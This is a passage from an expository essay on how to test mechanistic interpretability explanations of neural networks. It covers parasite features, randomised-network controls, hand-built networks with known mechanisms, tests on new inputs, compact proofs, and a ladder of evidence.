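The obvious restriction is to allow only linear conversions, such as rotations. This is reasonable if the network stores information linearly, which is often assumed but has exceptions. It also means that a network can fail the test, as the random Pythia models did. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that this restriction still isn't enough.

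Their example is a made-up rule of grammar by which masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are". No competent model of English follows this rule. Suppose a model has one coordinate g for gender, −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", which nothing downstream reads. Another coordinate n controls the verb, with "is" for negative values and "are" for positive ones. Both "man" and "woman" are singular, so n is −1 for each. Now define new coordinates

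u = g, v = n − g.

For "man", u is −1 and v is 0. If we replace u with 1, its value for "woman", and convert back, then g = 1 and n = v + u = 1. The model outputs "are", as the false rule predicts. But changing g alone would have had no effect. The conversion tied g, an unused gender signal, to n, the coordinate that controls the verb, so changing u changed both. The paper calls such a combination a parasite feature, and proves that linear conversions can create one whenever the two directions exist and the data are separated well enough. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

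A less contrived case comes from arithmetic. A person adding 27 and 64 carries a one to the tens column. The MIB benchmark had proposed that language models might have a variable for the carry. If so, replacing its value with its value in 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Searches using only rotations had failed to find this variable in Llama 3.1 8B. The interventions worked well when the method was given slightly more freedom by following the rotation with a linear conversion of two coordinates.

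The researchers then removed those two coordinates. The model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, while removing two random coordinates left it at about 99.1, so the model hardly needs the supposed carry variable to add. The researchers acknowledge that self-repair could hide some of the damage, but they could also link the same carry signal to changes in the answer by amounts other than 10, which have nothing to do with carrying.

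They also plotted the model's behaviour at each point in the two-coordinate space. In both parasitic cases, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the direction that changed the output. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, singular sentences already lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and plural sentences in the region that produces plural ones. Such a plot is a useful check on any proposed variable, because an intervention should move the network to the state it reaches by itself when the variable has that value.

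### Controls with random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects similar results from neural networks with random weights. Attribution methods, sparse autoencoders and circuit searches have all produced plausible explanations of computations that the networks never learned.

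The remedy it proposes is to run the whole method on many randomised copies of the network and count how many do at least as well as the real one:

p = (1 + number of copies that do at least as well) / (1 + number of copies).

If none of 20 randomised copies matches the real network, p is 1/21, about 0.048. The paper demonstrates the test on probes, simple classifiers trained to read some property from a network's activity. Probes on every layer of BERT, a language model from Google, predicted whether a film review was positive far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only those on the middle layers did significantly better than probes on the copies.

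Despite these results, BERT's other layers may still contain information about grammar. Much of it is already in the word vectors and remains after they pass through random layers. A test of what the trained layers add should therefore randomise them but keep the word vectors. The paper did this with a small Pythia model and the coordinates of places around the world. The word vectors alone explained about 45 percent of the variation in the coordinates, which fell to about 38 percent after they passed through random layers. The trained model's last layers did significantly better than the random ones, so training had added some information about geography.

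A related control keeps the trained network and randomises the explanation. In 2024, Claudia Shi and colleagues developed statistical tests for circuits, some of which compare a proposed circuit with randomly drawn ones. A circuit that recovers 90 percent of a behaviour is impressive if random circuits of the same size recover 10 percent, but not if they recover 85 percent.

Either control can show that a method finds an explanation regardless of what the network learned. The flexible conversions that fitted random Pythia models, for example, would fail. But the controls can't distinguish between two explanations that both depend on what the network learned, such as A alone and B alone in the OR network.

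### Networks with a planted mechanism

Researchers can use random networks to test whether a method finds mechanisms that aren't there, but they need a network with a known mechanism to test whether it finds real ones.

A network trained on data with a known rule may still solve the task in some other way. AttributionLab, a test environment for attribution methods published in 2023, avoids this problem by setting the network's weights by hand. We therefore know which input features the network uses, and can mark an attribution as wrong if it credits others. Tracr, a tool DeepMind researchers published the same year, compiles a short program into a transformer's weights, so we can compare the steps a method reports with the lines of the program.

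Failure on such a network is strong evidence against a method, but success is weaker evidence for it because compiled weights are much tidier than trained ones. When Shi and colleagues applied their tests to circuits from the literature, the circuits that people had built into a model met the criteria well, while those found in trained transformers met them to varying degrees.

### New inputs

Someone who understands how a network works should be able to predict its behaviour on inputs that were not used to develop the explanation. Sutter and colleagues found that even a flexible conversion can fail this test. Its accuracy was low on sentences with names that had not appeared in its training. It had learned to produce the right answers for particular names without capturing how the model keeps track of their order.

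Geiger and colleagues make prediction the main requirement for a good explanation. Suppose a child can say whether two pairs of shapes or faces are alike, and we think she uses the three-step algorithm. Then she should also succeed with up and down arrows, provided she can tell them apart. If she fails, whatever holds B₂ in her mind represents at most the sameness of the things we tried. They cite a 2025 study in which locating a language model's internal variables helped predict its answers on unfamiliar versions of a task. For instance, one can ask a model whether a price lies between two others, then switch from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira.

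A network might handle new inputs, such as arrows, correctly through a separate set of neurons, in which case the original account would predict the answers but get the mechanism wrong. So we have to repeat the interchange interventions with the new inputs, using the old conversion. If the same state still plays the role of B₂, that role is invariant. If we have to relearn the conversion for each kind of object, it resembles van Veelen's shifting coefficients, and the account is missing something.

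### Understanding as a shorter proof

Tests on new inputs always leave others untested, but a proof can cover every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues use the length of such a proof to measure how well someone understands a model.

Suppose a small transformer reads four numbers between 0 and 63 and should return the largest. The most direct way to prove how accurate it is is to run it on every possible list, which takes 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, runs. If we think an attention head gives the largest number the most weight and copies it to the output, we can instead check how the head weighs each number against every other, which takes 64 × 64 = 4,096 comparisons, and whether it copies each of the 64 numbers correctly. If every check succeeds by a wide enough margin, the model must be right on all the lists.

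Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies for proving the accuracy of 151 small transformers trained to find the largest number in a list. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations of it led to stronger guarantees. An explanation that only listed the outputs would not shorten the proof, because someone would still have to check every entry. A false explanation would fail the checks, or would only prove that the model is right on a small share of lists.

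The main obstacle is that real weights contain many small deviations with no pattern. A short proof has to use the worst case for each one, and these worst cases add up to a weak guarantee. Nobody has overcome this for a large language model. The standard is still good, because it penalises both an explanation that leaves out too much and one that is as long as the model's behaviour.

### What philosophers require of a mechanism

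*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) sets four conditions for an explanation to be mechanistic. It must be about the model itself, not the larger system of prompts and tools around it. It must also refer to things that exist in the model, trace the causes from input to output without gaps, and be falsifiable. Direct logit attribution meets only the first two conditions.

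They also distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which is agreement on outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires the explanation's intermediate activations to match the model's at each layer. Explanatory faithfulness is close to mechanistic faithfulness, but matching activations on ordinary runs is not enough, as the XOR lookup table showed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that the causal structure must also match, and testing that requires interventions.

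Williams and colleagues think interpretability researchers undervalue experiments on behaviour, such as looking for inputs on which a model fails. Two algorithms that agree on easy cases may make different mistakes on hard ones, so a model's mistakes can show which algorithm it uses.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a trained network contains one ideal explanation of its behaviour, which researchers try to extract, while Williams and colleagues expect several explanations, suited to different purposes. This difference is smaller in practice than it sounds, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi also hold that the best explanation for a reader depends on how much precision the reader needs. On either view, two incompatible accounts of what the same neurons compute cannot both be right.

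### From a sum to a mechanism

Evidence for a mechanism can be ordered by which rival explanations it rules out. Each step below adds to the ones before it.

1. The terms add up to the output. This excludes mistakes in arithmetic and poor approximations, but no rival explanation whose terms also add up.
2. Changing a part has the effect that its term implies, with a stated choice of what to hold fixed. This excludes terms that have nothing to do with the output, such as the temperature in Oslo.
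3. Changing parts together, or by both noising and denoising, reveals their interactions. This excludes accounts that credit one part with a joint effect or overlook a backup.
4. The method finds much less in randomised networks, and recovers mechanisms that people have planted. This excludes results that the method would have produced whatever the network had learned.
5. Internal states play the roles that the algorithm gives them when researchers swap the states between inputs, using a simple conversion. This excludes algorithms that get the right outputs by the wrong steps.
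6. Removing those states damages the behaviour, after allowing for self-repair, and swapping them moves the network to states it also reaches by itself. This excludes parasite features.
7. The same states keep their roles on new kinds of input, without a new conversion. This excludes lookup tables and mechanisms that operate only on the prompts in the study.
8. A proof based on the mechanism covers every input in some range and is much shorter than checking them one by one. This excludes exceptions that the experiments missed, up to the error that the proof allows.
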